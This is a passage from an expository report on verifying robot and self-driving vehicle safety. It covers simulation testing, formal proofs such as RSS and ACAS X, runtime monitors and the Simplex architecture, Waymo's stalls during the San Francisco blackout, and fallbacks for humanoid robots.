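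Liu and colleagues describe three problems that the simulated traffic uncovered in Autoware. In a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a car that had edged into its way, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, and the developers fixed it after hearing about it. Autoware also did not slow down for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout until they were in its path, which led to several crashes. Finally, it stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

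The physical track tests were small. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases, in which a dummy car turned across its path or a dummy child crossed the road. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in similar cases. Autoware drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars and again had collisions with them, including one with a car that ran a red light.

### What the simulator leaves out

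More simulation runs reduce the statistical error of an estimate but don't correct errors in the simulator. If a robot's planning fails once in a million miles and low sun blinds its camera once in 100,000 miles, a simulator without low sun will give a failure rate one-eleventh of the true rate, however long it runs. Simon Burton of Bosch argues in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that developers must validate the simulation before they use it to justify less testing on real roads.

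Sensors are among the hardest parts to simulate. The Michigan researchers avoided the problem by giving Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, both in simulation and in the Lincoln. Its crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. Warner and colleagues gave the truck imperfect information, but based the errors on a specification rather than on measurements of a real sensor. At 50 metres, the typical error in distance was two metres. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That is reasonable if smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones, but a steady error of half a metre could be worse than random errors of two metres that average out.

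Simulation results depend on how contact is modelled, even for a car that touches only the road. The Michigan braking limit of 7.06 metres per second squared assumes a friction coefficient of 0.72. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, the limit would be 3.9, and braking could not prevent a collision in any of the high-risk cut-ins. Friction and bending also affect whether a delivery robot can climb a kerb or an arm can lift a cup. Simulators usually simplify both, and the resulting small errors can change whether the cup slips in simulation.

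Simulated people also tend to be simpler than real ones. In the ACAS X tests, simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. Lee and colleagues did not model the earlier warnings that make real pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly, so their model overestimated the probability of some collisions. In the Michigan competency test, a car that cuts in keeps a constant speed whatever Autoware does. The simulated traffic does react, but the researchers modelled it on people driving among other people. Someone who knows that a car has no driver may step out in front of it more readily, and a match between simulated and past crash rates cannot show whether the model represents this behaviour accurately.

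Simulator errors cause more trouble in a search for failures, because a crash gets the same score whether it could really happen or only reflects a flaw in the simulator. Developers can check some of the crashes by repeating them on a track, but a few repetitions will not validate the estimated crash rate.

Learned world models may help simulate both sensor data and human behaviour. They are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, often as video, given what the robot does. Engineers do not have to write separate rules for glare, bicycles and umbrellas if the recordings contain them. Liu and colleagues mention Nvidia's Cosmos as a possible source of simulated sensor data and think world models could make simulated human behaviour more realistic over long periods, but conclude that more research is needed.

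World models also make validation harder. A generated video can look convincing even if a pedestrian walks behind a van and never reappears, or a wheel passes through a kerb. Crashes are rare in recordings, so a world model's predictions are likely to be least reliable for the events testers most need to study. Testers could check a model by running several robots through matching real and generated situations and comparing how often each robot fails. If the generated tests rank the robots in the same order as the real ones, developers can use them to choose between versions of the software. Developers can use them to estimate a crash rate only if the failure frequencies also match.

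### Can a simulator contain an event nobody conceived?

In one sense, a simulation can produce situations that no one wrote into it. In the Michigan simulation, a car edged into a roundabout at exactly the position that makes Autoware get stuck. This arose from the movements of many simulated cars. A world model might go further and generate a mattress sliding off a roof rack because one appeared in a recording that none of the developers had watched.

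A simulator that does not model water will never produce a flood, however long it runs. Burton considers simulation less suited to showing that a car can cope with unknown causes of failure, and concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

A simulator can produce unexpected combinations of the things its makers included, but nothing they left out. World models blur this distinction because they are trained on recordings whose full contents their makers do not know. But a world model may combine elements of those recordings in ways that could never happen, and it gives no reliable probability for events outside its training data. Testers therefore cannot weight such an event by p/q, the ratio of its real-world probability to its probability in the simulation, and include it in a failure rate.

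Real operation can supply some of what is missing. In a post for the University of York, Burton recommends reconstructing unexpected events from the field in simulation and creating many variations of them. Once somebody had reported the robot waiting on the Pittsburgh ramp, a company could simulate thousands of variations of that incident.

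## Formal proof and its assumptions about the world

Testers can simulate only a limited number of variations of an incident, but a formal proof about a model of the robot and its surroundings can cover all of them. For example, if the model lets an obstacle be anywhere and the robot drive at any speed up to 2 metres per second, the proof covers infinitely many combinations of position and speed. However, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that a proof cannot show whether the model is realistic.

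### Three methods of proof

In model checking, an engineer specifies a property and a model, which consists of a finite number of states and the possible steps between them. A program explores every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. Suppose a delivery robot's software checks the traffic light in one step and drives off in the next, and the property is that the robot never enters the road on red. The program would return the sequence in which the light is green at the check and turns red just before the robot drives off. On the street, the light might change in that fraction of a second only once in thousands of crossings.

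Every additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in a model, so engineers have to leave out most of the world. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) verified models of the software for several robots, including a mail-delivery robot with a rechargeable battery. Their models represent the physical robot only by the variables, operations and events available to the software. Some model checkers also accept probabilities for uncertain steps and calculate how likely an outcome is.

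In theorem proving, the engineer writes the model and the property as logical formulas and builds a proof with software that checks each step. The formulas can contain symbols instead of numbers, so one proof can hold for any braking strength, and a company that fits weaker brakes only has to substitute the new figure. The hard part is often finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step of the model. For a robot among stationary obstacles, a suitable invariant is that the nearest obstacle is further away than the robot's stopping distance. If the engineer cannot complete a proof, the property may be false, or it may be true and need a better argument.

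Reachability analysis uses a set of possible starting states, equations of motion, limits on disturbances and a length of time to calculate a region that contains everywhere the robot could be. If a robot's estimate of its position is accurate to within 0.1 metres and its speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, then after two seconds it must be between 1.7 and 2.3 metres ahead of its estimated starting point. It cannot have hit an obstacle 2.5 metres ahead of that point. For more complicated motion, the software usually calculates a simpler region that is somewhat too large. If this region overlaps an obstacle, the danger may be real or a result of the simplification. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a study that applied the method to two automated cars facing a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road.

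### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the company Mobileye. One of the rules is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case they consider, the car in front brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes gently. The smallest safe gap between them is

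d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The symbols are:

- d: the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car accelerates during the response time
- b_r: the least the rear car brakes after that
- b_f: the most the front car brakes

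Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

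The proof that this is enough has two parts. First, once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower until both have stopped, because it brakes harder. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero in both cases. Second, the argument extends to a journey of any length. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. It cannot hit the front car during that time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

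On a wet road, both braking rates might halve, which would raise the safe distance to 21 + 121 − 50 = 92 metres. The theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that a car following at 56.5 metres can avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car manages only 2 m/s², the rear car will hit the stationary front car at about 12 metres per second (27 mph).

The guarantee can also fail on a dry road. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car may hit it at about 6 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car is able to brake. Assuming a higher figure is safer but requires larger gaps. At the extreme, the rear car would treat every moving car as if it were standing still and keep 81.5 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values,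 since each is an assumption that drivers may make about one another.

The RSS proof requires the front car's maximum braking to be stronger than the rear car's minimum braking, but the statement of the result omits this condition. If the rear car braked at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula would give a safe distance of 1.25 metres. The cars could then touch after 0.65 seconds, before the rear car had begun to brake. This could matter in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest using a higher braking figure for robotic cars. A theorem prover would not accept the result without the missing condition, which is a good reason to have software check proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a software-checked proof that cars following RSS in the same lane do not collide.

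RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if the car beside it swerves into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachability analyses with a similar limit, which calculate where other road users could go but leave out behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash. RSS does require a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. Even so, a passenger's chance of being hurt depends partly on how often other people break the rules, which the theorem does not estimate.

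### Collision warnings for aircraft

ACAS X, whose prototype Lee and colleagues stress-tested in simulation, picks its instructions to pilots from a large table of scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to verify a version called run 13. They counted any approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a collision. The table was too large to verify directly, so they proceeded in three steps:

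1. For each instruction, they worked out a safe region, meaning the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction cannot collide.
2. They used a theorem prover to show that this holds for every permitted way of following the instruction, including climbing faster than it requires.
3. They compared the safe regions with the table's instruction at each of its 648.6 billion points.

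For a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, the comparison found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's instruction failed the safety condition but another instruction would have met it. The other 97.7% include points where no instruction met the condition, so not all of them were safe. The 2.3% is not a failure rate in flight, because aircraft encounter some points more often than others and the designers spaced the points more closely where danger was greater.

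In one counterexample, a climbing aircraft would have passed through the other aircraft's altitude well before they met. The table's instruction was not to climb, and a pilot who obeyed would have levelled off and collided about 20 seconds later. A major cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. They had also found this kind of behaviour independently through simulation, according to the fuller study by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*.

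Many of the counterexamples were less serious than they looked, because the first analysis required every instruction to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, while ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it later. The 2016 study also tested a condition that allows for a later correction, which reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

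Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because they did not check what ACAS X does between the points. The proof of the safe regions also assumes that the system has perfect information about both aircraft, the pilot obeys within a set time, and the other aircraft flies in a straight line. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the predecessor of ACAS X and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions and one pilot followed the controller. The proof does not cover such a case because it assumes that the pilot obeys the system.

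Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed the straight-line assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can also manoeuvre. They proved that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The proof still requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since a more agile one could force a collision. The earlier theorem also covered every permitted way for the pilot to follow an instruction, whereas this one shows only that a successful response exists.

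Such proofs take a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and automates the step of describing the boundary of a safe region. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues present the verified safety condition used in an independent evaluation of the final version of ACAS X, run 15.

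### A robot that avoids obstacles

Mitsch and colleagues proved several versions of obstacle avoidance for a wheeled robot. In the simplest, nothing else moves. The robot may speed up or choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is further away than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. The second is the distance it may travel before its next decision, plus the extra braking distance if it speeds up in the meantime.

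The stronger versions add terms for the movement of people and other obstacles. For a robot travelling at 1 metre per second that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds, the formulas give these distances:

| Version | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about others | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The robot never hits anything | They never move | 0.6 m |
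| Passive | The robot is never moving when a collision happens | They move at 1 m/s or less | 1.7 m |
| Passive friendly | The robot also leaves others room to stop | They also react within 1 second and can brake at 2 m/s² | 3.0 m |

If someone might run at 3 metres per second, the distance needed for passive safety rises from 1.7 to 3.9 metres. The stronger guarantees also slow the robot down. In a corridor with an obstacle 1.25 metres away, it can travel at up to 1.48 metres per second under the static version and 0.77 under the passive one. In a doorway with the frame 0.25 metres away, the limits are 0.61 and 0.13 metres per second. The passive limits are lower because that version allows for any obstacle to move.

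Passive safety permits a robot to stop directly in front of a cyclist who has no room to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but neither would have kept the Pittsburgh robot off the ramp. The robot met both conditions because it was standing still and the wheelchair user could stop before she reached it, even though stopping left her in the road.

A robot that never moves would satisfy every version in the table. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that a robot can make progress, for example by crossing an intersection without a collision. That proof assumes the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, since no robot could cross if something blocked the intersection forever.

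### What engineers can prove about neural networks

These proofs assume the position of the nearest obstacle is known. In many robots, a neural network supplies that position, and whether engineers can verify the network depends partly on whether they can specify the correct output.

For a network that steers an aircraft, engineers can often express "no collision" as a condition on numbers, because the inputs are quantities such as distances, angles and speeds. Claviere (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, describes replacing the 2-gigabyte tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with a 2.4-megabyte network. Verification software takes the network, a range for each input and the required output. One common method calculates the range of possible values layer by layer, but these ranges tend to become too wide. If two neurons always have the same value,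 somewhere between 1 and 2, their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only the ranges will put it between −1 and 1.

*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* shows how much can remain unproved even for a tiny network, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The researchers divided the possible encounters into 23.2 million small regions, of which 185,000 were critical for safety. They proved 21,400 of these safe, or 12%. The method relies on approximate bounds, so some of the others may be safe too.

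For networks that process camera images, researchers often prove a property called local robustness. They take a picture that the network labels correctly and show that the label stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than, say, 1%. This rules out errors from some of the invisible changes that made networks fail to recognise a car and a bus in Koopman and Wagner's examples. But if a pedestrian in the picture takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 1%, and the proof no longer applies.

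A proof that the network recognises pedestrians would be much more useful, but nobody knows how to state that property formally. The statement would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas and half hidden behind a van, but excluding people on posters. Developers train networks largely because they cannot write such a definition. They specify the task with labelled pictures instead, and a proof about those pictures does not extend to all pedestrians. Leahy and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. A robot often has to maintain its own simplified model of its surroundings, and it is not clear how to verify this model.

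Engineers can prove that the planning is safe if perception is accurate enough, and test perception separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hope to establish a rate of one death per billion hours this way, with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. They rely on separate sensing systems that can each detect the same object. If two systems each miss something dangerous about once in 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for each system.

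It is doubtful that the two systems fail independently, because heavy rain could affect both at once, just as separately written programs failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If one in a hundred failures of the first system coincided with a failure of the second, the joint failure rate would be more than 300 times the target.

### Does proof only move the uncertainty?

A safety theorem for a robot has the form "if these assumptions hold, there will be no collision", so collisions can happen only when an assumption fails. Suppose a car always keeps the distance proven safe for dry roads, but drives 10% of its miles on wet ones. The proof guarantees nothing for those miles, and only observation can show how often they end in a crash. A proof can therefore be seen as moving the uncertainty from the robot's behaviour to the assumptions. Showing that the assumptions fail less than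 once in a billion hours poses the same statistical problem as before.

Engineers also rely on assumptions that may not appear in the theorem, such as that the software matches the model and that the property is the right one to prove. Yan and colleagues reproduce a textbook example of a safety argument that lists "All hazards have been identified" among its assumptions, which nobody can establish in an open environment.

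The gap between model and machine also shows up in practice. One of the 11 case studies in the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) is a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements and combined proofs about the software with monitoring in simulation and on a physical test rig. In the experiments, requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

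Defenders of formal proof can reply that test results depend on assumptions too, and that testers often leave them unstated. A fleet's clean record over a dry summer depends on how well the tyres gripped the road, but it does not show how much more distance the cars will need in the rain. Engineers can calculate that from the RSS formula before any car has driven on a wet road. Checking an assumption is also often easier than testing the conclusion directly. Engineers can measure a car's braking on wet tarmac in an afternoon, whereas measuring its crash rate takes millions of miles of driving. The robot can check some assumptions itself while it works, and Mitsch and colleagues explain how to turn the conditions in their proofs into runtime monitors.

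This reply is convincing for quantities that someone can measure in time, such as a robot's own braking. It is weaker for the braking of the car in front, which the car behind can measure only once it has begun. Regulators could set an official limit for the calculation, but some cars would still be able to brake harder. The reply fails for assumptions that nobody realises they have made, because nobody will write a monitor for them. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that detect when a robot's model no longer matches the world, and note that existing monitoring techniques were not designed to do this.

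## Behavioural constraints enforced while the robot runs

Mitsch and colleagues' proof protects people only if the robot's software obeys the proven condition for speeding up. Engineers usually cannot prove that a large learned planner will obey such a condition, but they can add a separate component that checks each of the planner's commands and blocks any that would violate the condition. The condition then acts as a behavioural constraint, a limit on what the robot may do.

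A behavioural constraint specifies which commands the robot's software may issue in each state, where the state includes the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. To enforce a constraint, engineers need a quantity the robot can measure, a limit on that quantity, and a fallback action for the robot to take instead of exceeding the limit. They can enforce "stay below 1.5 metres per second" if the robot can measure its speed and brake, but they can't enforce "be considerate" because it doesn't specify a measurable quantity or a limit.

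A goal is something the robot should achieve, such as bringing a parcel to a certain door, whereas a constraint only rules out behaviour. The operational design domain concerns the robot's surroundings, which the robot often cannot control. If the domain includes only dry pavements, the company may add a constraint that the robot parks if its wheels start to slip. The specification includes all the constraints, along with requirements that no component enforces, such as delivery within an hour.

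### Who sets the limits

Robot makers set most constraints, and the quality of the evidence behind them varies widely. A braking test on wet tarmac can directly support a speed limit. Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from freeways in 2026 because of incidents. Other limits come mainly from caution. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company made its cars request human confirmation at some unlit traffic lights "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". Such caution is reasonable when evidence is scarce, but it doesn't establish when to revise the limit.

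Governments also set constraints. A recent California law lets emergency services send robotaxis a geofence, which marks an area on the map that the cars must avoid. In China, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines on 30 November 2026 that call for ways to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation by hand (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). Two days later, the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would require the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and limit excessive emotional companionship (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). Touch sensors could help enforce the rule on contact, but no sensor measures excessive companionship.

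### A complex controller with a simple backup

The Simplex architecture lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody can verify, by adding a simple, verified backup and a monitor that decides which of the two is in control. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a fast, unverified program for sorting a list. A verified component lets the program rearrange the items but not change them, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead.

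A monitor often cannot determine whether a driving command is correct, but it can check whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If so, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

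For a robot approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup can simply brake. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, T the time between checks, a the acceleration that the complex controller commands, and b the braking that the backup can rely on. The monitor allows the command if

v + aT ≤ v_max and d − vT − ½aT² ≥ (v + aT)² / (2b)

The first condition is the speed limit. The second is a rearranged form of Mitsch and colleagues' condition for stationary obstacles that uses the commanded acceleration instead of the robot's maximum. If either condition fails, the backup applies the brakes.

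Suppose a delivery robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s with a speed limit of 2 m/s, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes can provide 2 m/s². If the robot followed a command to accelerate at 1 m/s², it would travel 0.155 metres before the next check and then need 0.64 metres to stop, or 0.795 metres in total. If an obstacle is 0.75 metres away, the monitor rejects the command, and the backup stops the robot after 0.56 metres. The monitor would have allowed a command to hold the same speed, which needs 0.71 metres.

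A robot that starts with enough room to stop will therefore never hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the complex controller commands.

Sha lists three things that engineers still have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, both run on time, and the backup works despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. If the planner used so much computing power that it delayed a check by half a second, the robot could cover the 0.75 metres before the backup started to brake.

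### What enforcement adds to testing

Enforcement limits the robot's behaviour even in situations that nobody has tested. A 40-kilogram robot that cannot exceed 1.5 metres per second has at most 45 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 65 centimetres has when it lands. This holds in a carnival crowd or beside a burst water main, as long as the speed measurement and the brakes work. But the limit covers only speed, so it does not prevent other problems, such as the robot blocking a ramp.

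A monitor can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the planner gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to block one dangerous command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 hours. Testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to support that rate directly at 95% confidence. If they test the two parts separately, they need only a few hundred hours of driving to establish the planner's rate and about 3,000 staged dangerous commands, all of them blocked, to support the monitor's rate.

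The failures are not independent if the planner and the monitor share a sensor, because both will then miss whatever it cannot detect.

### Checking assumptions during operation

The guarantee also depends on the assumed deceleration. On a wet floor that allows only 1 m/s² instead of 2, the robot in the example would hit the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second, even though the backup started braking at 0.75 metres. A monitor can detect this by comparing the actual drop in speed with the model's prediction. A tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the speed by 0.2 metres per second. If it falls by only 0.1, the monitor should use the lower deceleration in future checks. That correction comes too late for the current stop, so the robot could test its brakes at the start of each trip. It would have to brake hard, because gentle braking cannot show how much grip is available.

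The robot can check some assumptions about people in the same way. Suppose its safe distance allows for people approaching at up to 1 metre per second. If the gap closes faster than the robot's speed plus that limit, the person must be moving faster than assumed. But the robot may detect this too late to stop before a collision. If someone runs towards it at 3 metres per second from 2 metres away, and it immediately brakes from 1.5 metres per second, they will collide half a second later, while the robot is still moving at 0.5 metres per second.

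In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) describe runtime verification, in which a monitor compares a formally stated property with a trace, the sequence of observations from a run. The monitor can do this while the robot works or afterwards. If it finds a violation during operation, it can switch the robot to a recovery mode. Unlike a proof, runtime verification covers only what happens in that run. It also cannot detect violations of every kind of requirement. Although a single reading can show that a robot has exceeded its speed limit, no finite record can show that it will never reach its destination. Engineers can add a deadline so that the monitor can detect a failure to arrive on time.

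### Recognising unfamiliar input

A robot that relies on a neural network also needs a way to detect inputs unlike the network's training data. One common detector measures how far the network's intermediate values for a new image are from those stored for the training images. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. In both cases, developers choose a threshold above which the robot slows down, stops or asks for help.

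Lowering the detector's threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also causes more false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes but also raises an alarm for 1% of familiar ones. It will then raise about 110 false alarms for every correct one. A robot that stops for every alarm will often be in the way, and a person who has to answer every alarm may stop checking closely.

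These detectors can also miss important cases. A network may compute nearly the same numbers for a wheelchair user seen from behind as for a shopping trolley, so the detector has no difference to find. Networks trained on the same pictures may all give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Deep water can look like a wet road, which the robot has encountered thousands of times, so the detector may not flag it as unfamiliar.

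Developers cannot measure how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs catches things nobody has thought of. They typically test it on substitutes, such as pictures of snow kept out of the training data, but a detector that recognises snow as unfamiliar may still miss floodwater. Unfamiliarity is also different from danger. A person in a carnival costume may be unfamiliar but easy to avoid, while a child running out from behind a parked car is a familiar danger.

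### Wrong, unobservable and conflicting limits

A monitor can reliably enforce a constraint that is itself wrong. Suppose a delivery company finds that its robots are sometimes still in the road when the lights change, so it adds a rule that a robot may start crossing only if at least 15 seconds of green remain. The robots now spend more time waiting on the kerb ramps, where they can get in other people's way. The monitor's log shows perfect compliance, so the problem will be found only by checking how the robots affect other people.

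Other constraints depend on something the robot cannot perceive. A car cannot see a geofence, so it relies on a message. During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A city supervisor contrasted such delays with the 30 seconds that the new state law requires. Waymo's flood restrictions had a similar weakness in Atlanta, where the water came before the official warning. Engineers can sometimes use a more cautious limit that the robot can check, such as "do not enter water if you cannot see the road surface", but the robot will then also stop at some harmless puddles.

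Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a hospital robot must stay 1 metre away from people and must not reverse, because it has no rear sensors. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and meets someone 0.5 metres wide in a 2-metre corridor. Passing with the required gap would take 2.1 metres, so the robot stops. If the person keeps walking, the gap shrinks below 1 metre and the robot has no permitted way to restore it. Engineers can search a model for such conflicts in advance and decide which rule gives way. Here, they could apply the distance limit only while the robot is moving. The monitor has no such decision to apply when a conflict arises that nobody foresaw.

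### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

Even a sensible constraint can create a new danger when a robot obeys it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

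Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

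The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops.

Waiting a few seconds for confirmation at a dark traffic light is cautious and usually harmless for a single car, but in a fleet the wait depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute. If twelve requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes. The stationary cars also hold up others, which may then need help themselves. Testers would have to simulate hundreds of cars sharing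 a limited number of assistants to find this problem in advance.

Waymo had found the confirmation rule effective in smaller outages. It has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but they also mean fewer human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often assistants prevented a car from making a mistake, and Waymo did not give that figure in its answer about the outage.

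In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. The car industry calls the state a car should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition", and Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 car must reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

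Waymos also became stranded for reasons unrelated to dark traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

On an industrial arm, an emergency stop typically cuts power to the motters while brakes hold the joints in place. The same stop would make a robot fall if it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If a 1.7-metre humanoid toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (16 mph), calculated as √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. A robot whose joints gave way would probably land more slowly, but it could still injure anyone within reach of the fall.

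In the Simplex architecture, the backup for a wheeled robot can be little more than a brake. A humanoid's backup has to keep the robot balanced, which requires power, working sensors, working motors and fairly complex software. This makes the backup harder to verify and more likely to share a fault with the main controller.

A robot can shorten a potential fall by lowering itself while it can still balance. In September 2026, Agility Robotics presented the Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories that detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours,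 but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about the risk to someone working beside one.

Sitting down also takes time. If it took two seconds and people approached at 1.5 metres per second, the robot would have to react while they were at least 3 metres away, which it cannot do at a blind corner. Sitting down also may not work if the fault is in a leg motor or the balance software. The robot may then fall whatever the monitor commands, and people will be protected only by their distance from it. The right fallback also depends on the task, since a robot carrying a pot of hot soup should not drop to its knees. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define in advance approved exit states for when a robot loses its permission to act.

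### Safety standards for balancing robots

At the end of 2026, no published international safety standard dealt specifically with balancing robots in industry. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots omits the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industry.

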